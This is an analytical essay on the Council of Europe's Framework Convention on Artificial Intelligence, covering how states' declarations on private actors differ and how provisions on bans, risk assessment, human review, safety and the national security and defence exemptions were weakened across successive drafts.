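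The clause ends with a safeguard that a Party, in carrying out the duty, may not derogate from or limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For Council of Europe members, these include the European Convention on Human Rights, which in some situations requires states to protect people from private parties as well as from officials. Stoyanova argues that the AI convention can reach companies indirectly in much the same way, by obliging states to regulate them and prevent harm. The safeguard preserves the older obligations without adding to them. It also has less judicial backing outside Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

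### The declarations so far

Only three of the 21 signatories had filed a declaration under the clause by 23 October 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Norway declared its choice when it signed on 5 September 2024. It undertook to apply Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors", without attaching conditions or naming any law.

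Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities. The rest of the declaration largely repeats the wording of the clause, including the reference to the treaty's object and purpose. Ukraine did not identify any of the measures, so other governments can tell which route it chose but not what Ukrainian companies will have to do. The choice may not be permanent, because Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and joining would bring its companies under the AI Act.

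The EU's declaration is the newest and most informative. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) approved the treaty for the EU on 21 April 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. The EU declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act, and that other EU law may also contribute. The Act sets out what this means for companies in far more detail than the treaty does.

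Naming a law in a declaration also limits the declaration's scope. The EU's declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union but does not mention development, whereas Norway's covers the activities of private actors in general. The wording could matter if a company built a system in the EU and offered it only elsewhere. Because the EU relies on the AI Act, an amendment to that law could also change how the treaty affects companies, even if the declaration stayed the same.

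The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom, which reportedly resisted full coverage of companies, have all signed without a declaration. A state may wait until it ratifies to make one, so the home countries of most leading frontier AI developers outside China have not yet committed to either route. Albania, the latest signatory, also made no declaration when it signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Treaty Database's record of changes.

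The register listed only the EU's ratification, and the convention was not yet in force. Norway and Ukraine have so far only declared what they intend to do if they become Parties.

### One company under two declarations

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and private employers in two countries use it. Both countries have ratified the convention, which is in force. The first made Norway's choice and the second made Ukraine's. The software ranks women below equally qualified men, and a rejected applicant suspects this.

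The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the ministers sent to the Parliamentary Assembly in March 2024, already contained the relevant articles. These articles lead to different answers in the two countries.

| What must the state do? | Country that applies the chapters | Country that takes other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the risk of biased ranking | Yes | Yes |
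| Have transparency and oversight requirements for such software | Yes, "adequate" ones that suit the context and risks (Article 8) | Only if it chooses this as its way of addressing the risk |
| Give the applicant enough information to contest the decision, and a way to complain | Yes, to the extent that its international obligations require a remedy and its legal system allows (Article 14) | The clause does not specifically require it, though other human rights law may |
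| Have measures that include documenting and monitoring the risks | Yes, in a form that fits the level of risk (Article 16) | The clause does not specifically require it |

The second government might point to its equality law and a voluntary code under which software companies test their products for bias. That could be enough if the two together dealt with the problem. The first government would also need to show that it had measures on information, complaints and risk management. In both countries the applicant would normally have to rely on national law.

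The declarations do not show which country is stricter with the company. The second might have a demanding statute on recruitment software, while the first might have covered several of its duties with official guidance. But the first country's choice also commits it to dealing with a list of subjects, and other Parties can question it on them.

The state's obligations also depend on who uses the software. If a ministry in the second country used it to hire staff, subparagraph (a) would require the state to apply the convention to that use, so the chapters would govern it. A bank's use of the same product would still fall under "other appropriate measures."

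The software might run on a general-purpose model from a frontier AI developer. According to paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters meant to cover every activity from a system's design to its retirement, whoever carries it out, which would include the developer's work. But the final text does not divide responsibility among the developer of the model, the company that built the ranking software and the employer that used it, so the state would have to decide how to do that under either declaration.

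### The criticism and the reply

The Parliamentary Assembly received the draft on 20 March 2024 and gave its opinion in April under an urgent procedure. It regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report called the system of declarations "far from ideal for legal certainty and predictability". It also called the separate treatment of companies a significant loophole, because private entities develop and deploy so many AI systems.

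The clause departed from what the Assembly had wanted, particularly in accepting voluntary measures. In 2020 the Assembly had said that ethical principles and policies which companies adopt voluntarily are not sufficient to regulate AI, partly because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer in the negotiations, objected on similar grounds when they ended, seeing "an important protection gap" in an approach that treated companies differently and allowed non-binding regulation. The day before agreement was reached, the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for a duty on states to create a legal and regulatory framework against violations by both public and private actors. The final clause imposes a duty, but a state may be able to meet it without creating any new legal framework.

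An earlier letter to the American Secretary of State, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself and not ask every other country to give up safeguards. The final clause partly answers this objection, because Norway and the EU remain free to apply the chapters in full. But they cannot rely on other Parties doing the same, as they could have under the June 2022 draft.

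Paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report answers these criticisms by stating that the obligation is binding, that all Parties should comply with it, and that only the nature of their measures may vary. This is correct as far as it goes, and it means the clause is not simply an exemption for companies. Under the American proposal of 2023, by contrast, a state that declared nothing would have had no duty of this kind.

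The draft opinion went further, objecting that the clause conflicts with states' existing obligation to protect people from abuses by private actors. That objection is hard to reconcile with the clause's final sentence, which expressly preserves such obligations. The complaint about legal certainty is stronger. A Party with no measures on private-sector AI would plainly be in breach, and so, probably, would one whose measures had nothing to do with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most governments' measures will fall between these cases and full application of the chapters, and the clause gives very little guidance on whether such measures are enough.

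Stoyanova views the treaty as a whole more favourably, arguing that abstract wording does not necessarily mean weaker obligations, because human rights law can supply the content. Courts or the Parties could develop this clause in that way. However, the drafting history may count against a demanding interpretation. Stoyanova notes that the rules of treaty interpretation allow interpreters to use earlier drafts as a supplementary aid, and in this case states replaced draft wording that held companies to the convention's requirements with something looser.

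Ævarsdóttir did not propose amending the clause, because she thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen the compromise. She saw the duty to report on private-sector measures, part of the same compromise, as some compensation. She also expected every Council of Europe member that ratified to apply the chapters to companies, and the Assembly strongly called on them to do so. Norway and the EU have since chosen to apply them. Ukraine, also a member, chose the other option about a year after the Assembly's appeal, and the remaining 13 member states that have signed had not declared a choice by late October 2026.

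## From bans and set methods to general principles

Every Party must apply Chapters II to VI to its own use of AI, and Norway and the EU have undertaken to apply them to private companies as well. Most of the duties in those chapters were firmer or more specific in at least one earlier draft.

The table below follows nine duties from the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), through the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), to the adopted text. The July and December 2023 drafts share a column because they match on most of these points.

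| Duty | June 2022 | January 2023 | July and December 2023 | Adopted text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Three practices "shall be banned" (Art. 14) | None | None | None |
| Moratorium or ban | States must make one possible for systems with unacceptable risks (Art. 13) | States must make one possible where an authority thinks it "appropriate and necessary" (Art. 24) | States must "put in place mechanisms" for one, or for other measures | States must "assess the need" for one, or for other measures (Art. 16(4)) |
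| Risk assessment | A method "based on the model set out in the Appendix" (Art. 11) | "Effective guidance" for providers and users (Art. 24) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | The same four tasks, "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate" (Art. 16) |
| Duties on AI providers and users | "All necessary" preventive and mitigating measures (Art. 12) | "Sufficient" measures (Art. 25) | "Sufficient" measures, with nobody named | Measures to prevent and mitigate risks, with nobody named |
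| Safety and security | "Ensure" adequate requirements (Art. 5(8)) | The same, "in accordance with its domestic law" (Art. 16) | July: "appropriate measures to ensure" them. December: rival "promote" and "ensure" wording | "As appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI (Art. 12) |
| Human review of decisions | A right (Art. 7(2)) | A right (Art. 20) | July: none. December: a reference to its "importance" | None |
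| Publication of risk information | None | None | Required "where appropriate" | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | December only, in brackets (Art. 19) | None |
| Testing before first use | None | None | Required "if appropriate" | Required "where appropriate", and again after significant modification (Art. 16(2)(g)) |

The bans and the appendix disappeared in the second half of 2022. The right to human review and the named duties for providers followed in the first half of 2023. The publication rule, the whistleblower article and the duty to create moratorium mechanisms were still in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft. The whole article on risk management was in brackets in that draft, and its wording was almost unchanged since July, so delegations must have settled it in the last three months of negotiations.

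### The bans and the power to suspend a system

Article 14 of the June 2022 draft prohibited public authorities from using AI with biometrics (measurements of the body, such as faces or fingerprints) to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. It also banned social scoring that decides who gets essential services if it led to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour. Finally, it banned any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was unnecessary in a democratic society.

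These bans varied in precision. The biometrics ban was clear but extremely broad, and because it had no exceptions, it would have prohibited an airport gate that matches a traveller's face to a passport photograph. The catch-all ban added little to human rights law, which already requires governments to justify interfering with people's rights in much the same terms. Only the ban on social scoring applied to companies as well as public authorities.

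In October 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor issued an opinion on the planned treaty. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Supervisor wanted a ban on AI systems that create social or ethnic rankings, recognise faces in public spaces or categorise people by their emotions. The chair's next draft, less than three months later, contained no bans.

Part of the catch-all remained for a while as a condition. Article 5 of the January 2023 draft required any interference with human rights from a public authority's use of AI to be lawful, necessary and compatible with "core values of democratic societies". By July that wording had been removed too, and states only had to make AI activities compatible with their existing human rights obligations. Article 4 of the adopted text is similar. An abusive social scoring scheme could still breach it, but a critic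 would have to show which human rights obligation each scheme violates, which a ban would have made mostly unnecessary.

The power to impose a moratorium, a temporary suspension, went through more stages. The June 2022 draft required states to provide for a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems with unacceptable risks. A government could use this power only if it had identified the risk "on an objective basis" and found that no other measure could mitigate it. The state also needed an independent review procedure through which it could lift the ban later.

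In January 2023 the chair replaced these conditions with the judgement of the "competent domestic authority". This made the clause less exact but gave the authority more discretion, since it no longer had to show that nothing else would work. The draft obliged states to have the legal means to impose a moratorium or ban. A commentary from the time, *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, understates the clause by describing it as states reserving the right to impose one, because states can restrict AI without a treaty's permission.

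The July 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention required mechanisms for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The last four words would already have let a state comply without any power to ban. Article 16(4) of the adopted text replaced this duty with a duty to "assess the need" for such measures. A state has to make this assessment only for uses that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 111 of the Explanatory Report confirms that each Party decides both what is incompatible and whether a ban is the right response.

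A government that never finds a use incompatible therefore never has to assess anything. One that does would normally have to act anyway, since Article 4 requires it to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. But the treaty no longer guarantees that a government will have the legal power to impose a ban before it needs one. Paragraph 112 of the Explanatory Report brings back most of the June 2022 conditions for using a ban, including an unacceptable risk, a search for milder measures and a review procedure.

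### The empty appendix and the duties that relied on it

The risk method was central to the June 2022 draft. Each state would adopt a method for assessing AI systems, based on a common model in an appendix, with "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying those with significant risks. A finding of significant risk would trigger the duties on providers and users, and a finding of unacceptable risk could lead to a moratorium or ban.

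The appendix contained only the words "Under development". States were being asked to accept a binding method before anyone had written it, which is a reasonable ground for hesitation. But the draft did let the Parties keep the method current by unanimously revising the appendix, and the new version would take effect 30 days after the Secretary General received notice of it.

The January 2023 draft dropped the appendix and the revision procedure. It required states to give AI providers and users "effective guidance" on assessing and reducing risks. Among other things, the guidance had to take account of the people whose rights were at stake and provide for repeated assessments over a system's life. Providers and users still had their own duties.

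The July 2023 draft was firmer in one respect. Instead of guidance, it required each state to "take measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and it listed eight features these measures should have. The list included "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures", but the text no longer specified who had to carry them out.

Article 16 of the adopted text keeps the basic duty and lists seven features, including monitoring and documentation of risks, neither of which has a qualifier of its own. Other features became looser. The July draft called for states to "integrate the perspective of all relevant stakeholders", whereas the adopted text has them "consider, where appropriate," those perspectives. The article also no longer mentions the duration and reversibility of harm, although paragraph 108 of the Explanatory Report still calls them very important.

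The final text also dropped the word "sufficient". Article 16(3) requires states to have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed". The non-binding commentary is stricter than the treaty on this point, since paragraph 109 describes Article 16 as introducing a requirement to apply "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures".

Testing before first use is the clearest gain. The June 2022 draft did not require it and only obliged states to offer developers a supervised environment for testing. The July 2023 draft listed prior testing as one possible mitigating measure. The adopted text makes it a separate item and extends it to significantly modified systems. The extension is useful because developers often update AI systems after release, and an early test may be a poor guide to a later version.

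The testing clause is still far from a testing standard. The words "where appropriate" let each state choose which systems need a test. The clause does not specify who should run the test, what dangers it should look for, or what happens if a system fails. According to paragraph 109, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The transparency articles in the 2022 and January 2023 drafts went further by requiring states to have "auditability requirements", but these had been removed by July.

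In July 2023, the chair introduced a provision that would have required developers or users, "where appropriate", to publish information about their efforts to deal with risks. The provision was later removed, but it had not been in the June 2022 draft, so its removal did not weaken the opening proposal. The adopted text requires documentation but does not require anyone to publish it. Paragraph 109 adds that documentation "may include public reporting of adverse impacts".

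Whistleblower protection appeared even later. The bracketed Article 19 of December 2023 would have obliged states to take "appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers" in relation to AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final text has no such article. Only paragraph 64 of the Explanatory Report remains, and it begins "One option, in some cases, could be to provide for some form of protection". It covers internal whistleblowers who report misconduct or the truth about companies' public statements, and refers to the Committee of Ministers' 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers.

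Both clauses addressed the problem that outsiders usually cannot see how a developer assesses its own risks and depend on what it publishes or what its staff disclose. Without these clauses, a Party can meet Article 16 with documents that only the developer and an authorised public body read. Article 14 gives people affected by an AI system some access to information, but mainly so that they can contest decisions about themselves.

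### Safety, liability and the other principles

The June 2022 draft required states to ensure that "adequate" requirements existed for safety, security, data quality, cybersecurity and robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly under difficult conditions). "Adequate" was imprecise, but a state still had to have some requirements on each subject, and this remained true through July 2023.

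The December 2023 draft shows that delegations were deciding whether to keep this duty. The sentence required states to take appropriate measures to ensure that adequate requirements applied. If delegations kept a group of bracketed words inside it, states would instead have to take measures to "promote reliability, safety, validity and trust", and these measures "could include" requirements.

The final Article 12 follows the second version and softens it. Each Party must, "as appropriate", promote reliable AI systems and trust in their outputs. Its measures "could include" requirements on quality and security, but need not. A state could comply by supporting voluntary technical standards and informing the public about them. The article no longer mentions safety, robustness or cybersecurity. Paragraph 85 of the Explanatory Report mentions all three, and paragraph 87 adds that AI systems should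 be "secure and safe by design". The commentary therefore makes the treaty's safety clause look stronger than it is.

The accountability article became weaker in one respect and broader in another. In June 2022 it called for a continuous chain of "accountability, responsibility and legal liability" for unlawful harm. By July 2023 it no longer mentioned legal liability, which can mean compensation or a fine, and covered accountability for violations of human rights. In December some delegations wanted states only to "seek to ensure" accountability, but Article 9 of the final text kept "ensure". It also covers "adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law", so it applies even where nobody can prove a violation of an individual's rights.

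The January 2023 draft had an article on public health and the environment. The July draft dropped it, and the December draft restored it with the environment in brackets. The adopted treaty has no such article. Its preamble encourages states to consider wider risks to public health and the environment, and Article 19 includes environmental implications among the matters for public consultation.

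Two smaller changes suggest that states were not simply cutting burdens on companies. The July 2023 draft only "called upon" states to adopt measures against inequality, but under Article 10(2) of the final text, each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain them, in line with its existing human rights obligations. A duty that would have helped developers also became weaker. The June 2022 draft required states to ensure that supervised test environments were available to AI providers and users, whereas Article 13 only calls upon states to enable them "as appropriate".

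### Human review and the right to know

Article 7 of the June 2022 draft would have given people a right to human review of decisions affecting their rights that an AI system made or substantially informed. The right covered "legal rights and interests" as well as human rights, so it could have applied to an ordinary dispute over a contract or a bill. National law would have determined the grounds for using it, and states could have restricted it for reasons such as national security or public safety.

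The January 2023 draft kept the right but limited it to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. In July the chair replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under the law that already applied. The December text introduced that duty with a phrase on the importance of human review or, in an alternative version, oversight. The final text contains neither version of the phrase.

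The trigger for the safeguards also changed. Article 15(1) applies where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". Paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report leaves each Party to judge, in light of its existing human rights law, whether a system's impact is significant. Paragraph 103 gives human review before or after a decision as an example of what effective guarantees should include. It also recommends that, where appropriate, AI systems have operational limits they cannot override, and that the people overseeing them have the competence and authority to do the job.

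Suppose a public agency's software rejects a family's application for housing. Under the June 2022 draft, the family could have asked for a human to review the decision, on whatever grounds national law allowed. Under the adopted text, the state must make effective safeguards available only if it first concludes that such software has a significant impact on human rights. Human review would be an obvious safeguard, but a state might argue that an appeal to a tribunal is enough.

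The family does gain from later drafting. Article 14(2) requires measures that give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and an effective way to complain to the authorities. The complaint route was still in brackets in December 2023 but stayed in the final text.

The first three drafts also gave people a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. That option was gone by December 2023. Article 15(2) now requires states to "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context," people are told they are interacting with AI.

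### What the qualifying phrases do

Some of these phrases were there from the start. "Where appropriate" appears four times in Articles 5 to 15 of the June 2022 draft. That phrase and close variants such as "as appropriate" appear eight times in Articles 4 to 16 of the final text. The June 2022 draft required states only to "strive to ensure" public consultation, but it phrased no other duty that way. Articles 4 to 16 of the final text use "seek to" four times.

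Each phrase changes a duty differently.

The phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a government comply through laws it already has, as long as they do what the treaty requires. It became common in the December 2023 draft and is a smaller concession than it sounds, because even a bare duty to "ensure" something rarely requires a new law if the old one works. A change in Article 1 probably matters more. The June 2022 draft required states to take the necessary measures "in [their] domestic legislation". The final text also accepts administrative and other measures, so a state can now use official guidance where it would once have needed a statute.

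A state that must ensure a result is in breach when the result does not occur, whereas a state that must "seek to ensure" it may comply by making a serious attempt. Suppose a tax office's chatbot does not reveal that it is a machine. According to paragraph 104 of the Explanatory Report, chatbots on government websites would probably require a notice. Under a plain duty to ensure notice, its absence would be strong evidence of a breach. Under Article 15(2), the government could reply that it had instructed every agency to label its chatbots and was correcting the one that had not.

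"As appropriate" lets each state decide when or how far a duty applies. For public consultation under Article 19, the phrase leaves the topics, frequency and methods to the Parties, according to paragraph 121. A state must still apply the treaty in good faith, so it could hardly claim that testing is never appropriate for any AI system. But a government that exempts one category of systems will usually have a plausible reason.

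Article 12 combines "as appropriate", "promote" and "could include" in a single sentence. The first lets a state decide when to act, the second requires it only to encourage a result, not to achieve one, and the third makes actual requirements optional. It would be difficult to show that any government with an AI policy had breached the article.

References to national law may weaken the treaty less than they appear to. The January 2023 draft repeated "in accordance with its domestic law" in many of its articles, which could have let states narrow their duties to fit their own laws. According to the Explanatory Report, references to domestic law in the final treaty matter only where that law protects human rights better than international law does (paragraph 126), and they do not excuse a state from its international obligations (paragraph 40).

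### The case for general wording and the Supervisor's objection

In paragraph 49, the drafters describe the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality", so that states can apply them flexibly in many rapidly changing contexts. The principles state the reasons for rules, and each state sets the rules in its national law.

They give further reasons elsewhere in the Explanatory Report. The negotiating states have different legal systems and traditions, and already have detailed human rights regimes with their own courts and procedures. AI is used in settings as different as credit scoring, border control and medicine, and will bring problems that nobody could foresee when the Convention was drafted. For risk management in particular, paragraph 106 assumes that the Parties are "best placed" to make the regulatory choices.

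This is a good argument for some of the articles. An exact transparency rule written for a recruitment tool might make no sense for a medical scanner, and a technical standard from 2024 could be out of date before the treaty enters into force.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) took the opposite view in a statement on 11 March 2024, the first day of the last negotiating session. The EDPS accepted that national legal systems need some flexibility and that the treaty would not apply directly inside each country. But it thought such general and "largely declarative" provisions would "inevitably lead to divergent application", which would undermine legal certainty and much of the point of having a treaty. One aim of the treaty had been a level playing field for AI developers and users in Europe and beyond.

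In the statement, the Supervisor also criticized the lack of "red lines", uses of AI that the treaty would prohibit from the outset. The Supervisor recalled that these had received very broad support in CAHAI, the earlier preparatory committee. The latest drafts of the treaty and its commentary gave governments neither clear criteria for prohibited uses nor specific examples. The Supervisor pointed to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine and its additional protocol prohibiting human cloning as a model.

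Other organizations shared at least some of this concern. According to the Council of Europe's report of the session, the Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the critical statement that the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made at the end, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, joined part of it.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because EU law will keep many Parties' rules similar, and other Parties may copy it or choose similar rules for their own reasons. But the Convention's wording clearly permits wide differences. One state could make safety tests compulsory under Article 12 while another only promoted voluntary standards, and both would have a good case that they were complying.

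Changing technology is also a weak argument against bans. The June 2022 ban on social scoring described what someone does to people, not a particular technique, so a ban like it can stay useful for decades. A poorly drafted ban, such as the sweeping one on biometrics, can catch harmless uses, but states could have added exceptions.

The same argument does not fully explain why the negotiators dropped the risk method. The June 2022 draft would have let the Parties update a detailed appendix without renegotiating the treaty. The unanimity requirement might have slowed updates, since any Party could block one, but the negotiators could still have included detail without making it permanent.

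Paragraph 49 concerns only the chapter of principles, which covers subjects such as transparency, accountability and reliability. It does not explain why states replaced a right to human review or a duty to create moratorium mechanisms, because those provisions belong to other chapters. For those provisions, the drafters cite national discretion, which is a legitimate preference but does not show that exact rules would have failed. The biomedicine example only partly supports the Supervisor. The ban on cloning is in a later protocol, so the example also fits the view that exact prohibitions can follow a general treaty.

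### HUDERIA, the method that became guidance

The planned risk method now exists outside the treaty as HUDERIA, guidance for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had envisaged it as a "uniform model" for impact assessments, according to a paper by ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that research such assessments. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal.

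The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is much more specific than Article 16. Its method has four parts. For example, a city that wants software to flag benefit claims for possible fraud would normally start with a context-based risk analysis.

1. The city describes the software's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. It looks for risk factors in where the software will operate, how the developer built it and how staff will use it. It then makes a first estimate of each possible harm, considering how serious it is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it and how likely it is. At this stage the city can also conclude that AI is the wrong solution.
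2. It consults people whom the software may affect, such as benefit claimants, and uses what they report to correct and extend its analysis.
3. It examines the potential harms again in more detail and decides which ones need attention first.
4. It writes a plan for reducing the harms and giving people access to remedies, and it reviews the assessment as the software or its surroundings change.

The analysis in the first part also filters out low-risk systems to spare them a long procedure. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page calls this triage. The common method in the June 2022 draft was meant to sort systems in much the same way, but with legal consequences for those it identified.

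HUDERIA has no such consequences. The 2026 text describes it as "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance". It is not even "an interpretative aid" for the convention, so a critic cannot easily use it to argue that a state's own risk rules are too weak. Parties may use all, part or none of it, as long as they meet their treaty obligations. The ministers' 2023 terms of reference had already specified a non-binding method well before the negotiations ended.

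A duty to use a common method was proposed in 2022, before such a method existed. A detailed method now exists, but its use is optional. Paragraph 106 of the Explanatory Report still gives a "uniform approach" to risk assessment as the purpose of Article 16, but paragraph 107 lets Parties choose their own approaches and methodologies.

The guidance came after the treaty was complete. The committee that had negotiated the convention adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. On 25 February 2026, the ministers approved resources for the risk analysis, with lists of risk factors and sensitive sectors.

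The new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has taken over the work. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) set deadlines for five more components. Guidance on risk analysis and consultation, and recommendations on roles and responsibilities, are due by the end of 2026. Guidelines for public procurement, a study of compatibility with other frameworks, and templates for the paperwork are due a year later. The committee must also set up an online platform by mid-2027 to collect examples of how organisations use HUDERIA.

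There are some signs of interest in HUDERIA. At the committee's April 2026 meeting, South Korea and Egypt, neither of which negotiated the convention, stressed the value of aligning national approaches with models such as HUDERIA, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Several organisations applying for observer status said they used or drew on it. Neither fact shows how often anyone completes an assessment, or whether one has changed or stopped a project.

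At the same meeting, the committee discussed the recommendations on roles and responsibilities and asked for a draft to consider at its October 2026 session. The treaty does not divide tasks between the developer of an AI model and the organisations that build on it or use it, and the recommendations could help to do so. They will be advice, whereas the June 2022 draft of the treaty would have given providers and users legal duties to reduce risks.

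## What the treaty leaves out: security, defence and research

Article 3 of the convention excludes three kinds of activity, whether a public authority or a company carries them out. A state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security (Article 3(2)). Research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 3(3)). National defence is outside the treaty altogether (Article 3(4)). Only the defence exclusion was in the chair's first draft.

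| Text | National security | National defence | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A ground for restricting certain procedural rights (Art. 8) | Excluded (Art. 4(2)) | Covered by two principles (Art. 5(1) and (2)) |
| January 2023 | No exclusion, but states may restrict certain rights in "a legitimate public interest" (Art. 21) | Excluded (Art. 4(3)) | Mentioned only as something to encourage (Art. 17) |
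| July 2023 | A ground for exceptions to the principles, where existing law already allows them | Same as national security | Exempt unless testing or other use could interfere with rights (Art. 4(2)) |
| December 2023 | Four rival clauses | Exclusion proposed again | Rival clauses, ranging from exemption to express coverage |
| Adopted text | States "shall not be required" to apply the treaty | Outside the scope | Exempt before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights |

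### National security

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered security services' AI, except AI for national defence. Article 8 let states restrict the procedural rights in Article 7, such as human review, if the restriction was provided for by law and was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Dutch organisation ALLAI thought even these conditions were too permissive, and in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) it asked for a formal process and a time limit for each restriction.

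By December 2023, delegations were considering four ways to give security activities more room, which the Council of Europe published side by side:

- Option A would not have required a state to apply the convention to AI that protects "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence work. The exemption held only if the activities complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.
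- Option A2 was similar but left out the condition about democratic institutions.
- Under option B, the convention would not have limited the measures that a state "determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its international obligations.
- Option C let a state restrict the application of the convention's provisions if the activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law.

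Option C was closest to ordinary human rights law, because a state would have had to show that the activity was necessary. Option B also mentioned necessity but left the state to judge it.

Article 3(2) follows option A with looser wording. Its exemption covers activities "related to the protection of" national security interests, which is wider than activities that protect them, and the interests no longer have to be "essential". It also replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under option A, a security service that used AI for unlawful surveillance would have lost the exemption, so the convention would have applied. The final wording may also set a condition, or it may only state what the Parties expect. Other international law would still apply to the surveillance under either reading.

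Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report supports a narrow reading of the national security exemption. The exemption applies "only if and insofar as" activities relate to national security, and any interference with human rights must have a basis in law. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake. But Article 3(2) does not specify who decides whether they are, and a state does not have to declare that it is using the exemption.

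The EU had pressed for the exclusion and wanted the treaty to match its AI Act. According to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, the Act's exclusion rests on an article of the EU's founding treaty that leaves national security to the member states. Digital Watch also links the convention's exemptions to the Act, but it lists an exemption for law enforcement that the adopted text does not contain.

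The critics replied that human rights law already allows for security concerns. The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO), which represents civil society at the Council of Europe, made this argument in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict many rights for security reasons, provided each restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO therefore wanted the AI treaty to mention security only as a ground for such restrictions, or not at all. It also rejected the argument that the European Convention would apply anyway, because that convention does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico.

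The final clause partly answers CINGO by requiring respect for "applicable" international human rights law. For states outside Europe, this can include the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which CINGO cites as setting similar limits. But states already have these obligations, and the exemption frees them from what the AI treaty adds, such as documenting risks and overseeing how a system is used. A duty to obey human rights law is a weak substitute for such records, because secret surveillance is hard to challenge without them.

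In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin (2024) of the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) call the clause a blanket exemption that does not fit the European Court of Human Rights' practice of weighing each restriction. They acknowledge that the Court has been inconsistent about how much discretion it gives governments.

In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly's committee proposed, in the draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report, to replace Article 3(2) with wording close to option C, extend that wording to national defence and delete the separate defence exclusion. The ministers adopted the treaty with both clauses intact.

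### National defence and dual-use systems

The defence exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding treaty, the Statute. Article 1(d) of the Statute places "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope, and the drafters copied this wording into Article 3(4) of the Convention.

The first two drafts excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". The scope article of the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft did not include this exclusion, and the draft instead treated defence, like national security, as a possible ground for exceptions. The exclusion returned as a proposal in December. The final wording is broader than the original because it covers any matter relating to defence, not just systems with a defence purpose. Unlike Article 3(2), it has no condition about international law, although paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report notes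 that international law still covers military AI.

In 2022 the ICJ asked the committee to delete the exclusion. It argued that human rights law applies to armed forces even though the Council of Europe has no authority over defence. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some of their obligations in wartime, which would be unnecessary if it did not apply in war. ALLAI accepted the exclusion but wanted the Parties to commit to preventing an AI arms race and the spread of autonomous weapons. The treaty contains no such commitment.

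The ICJ's argument makes it doubtful that the Statute required such a broad exclusion. But deleting the clause might not have changed much, because a government could still have cited the Statute to argue that the treaty did not cover its military AI.

Many AI systems are dual-use, with both civilian and military or security uses. Japan raised this problem in its 2022 comments, doubting that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended uses while it was still being designed. It also asked how "national defense" differed from the broader term "national security".

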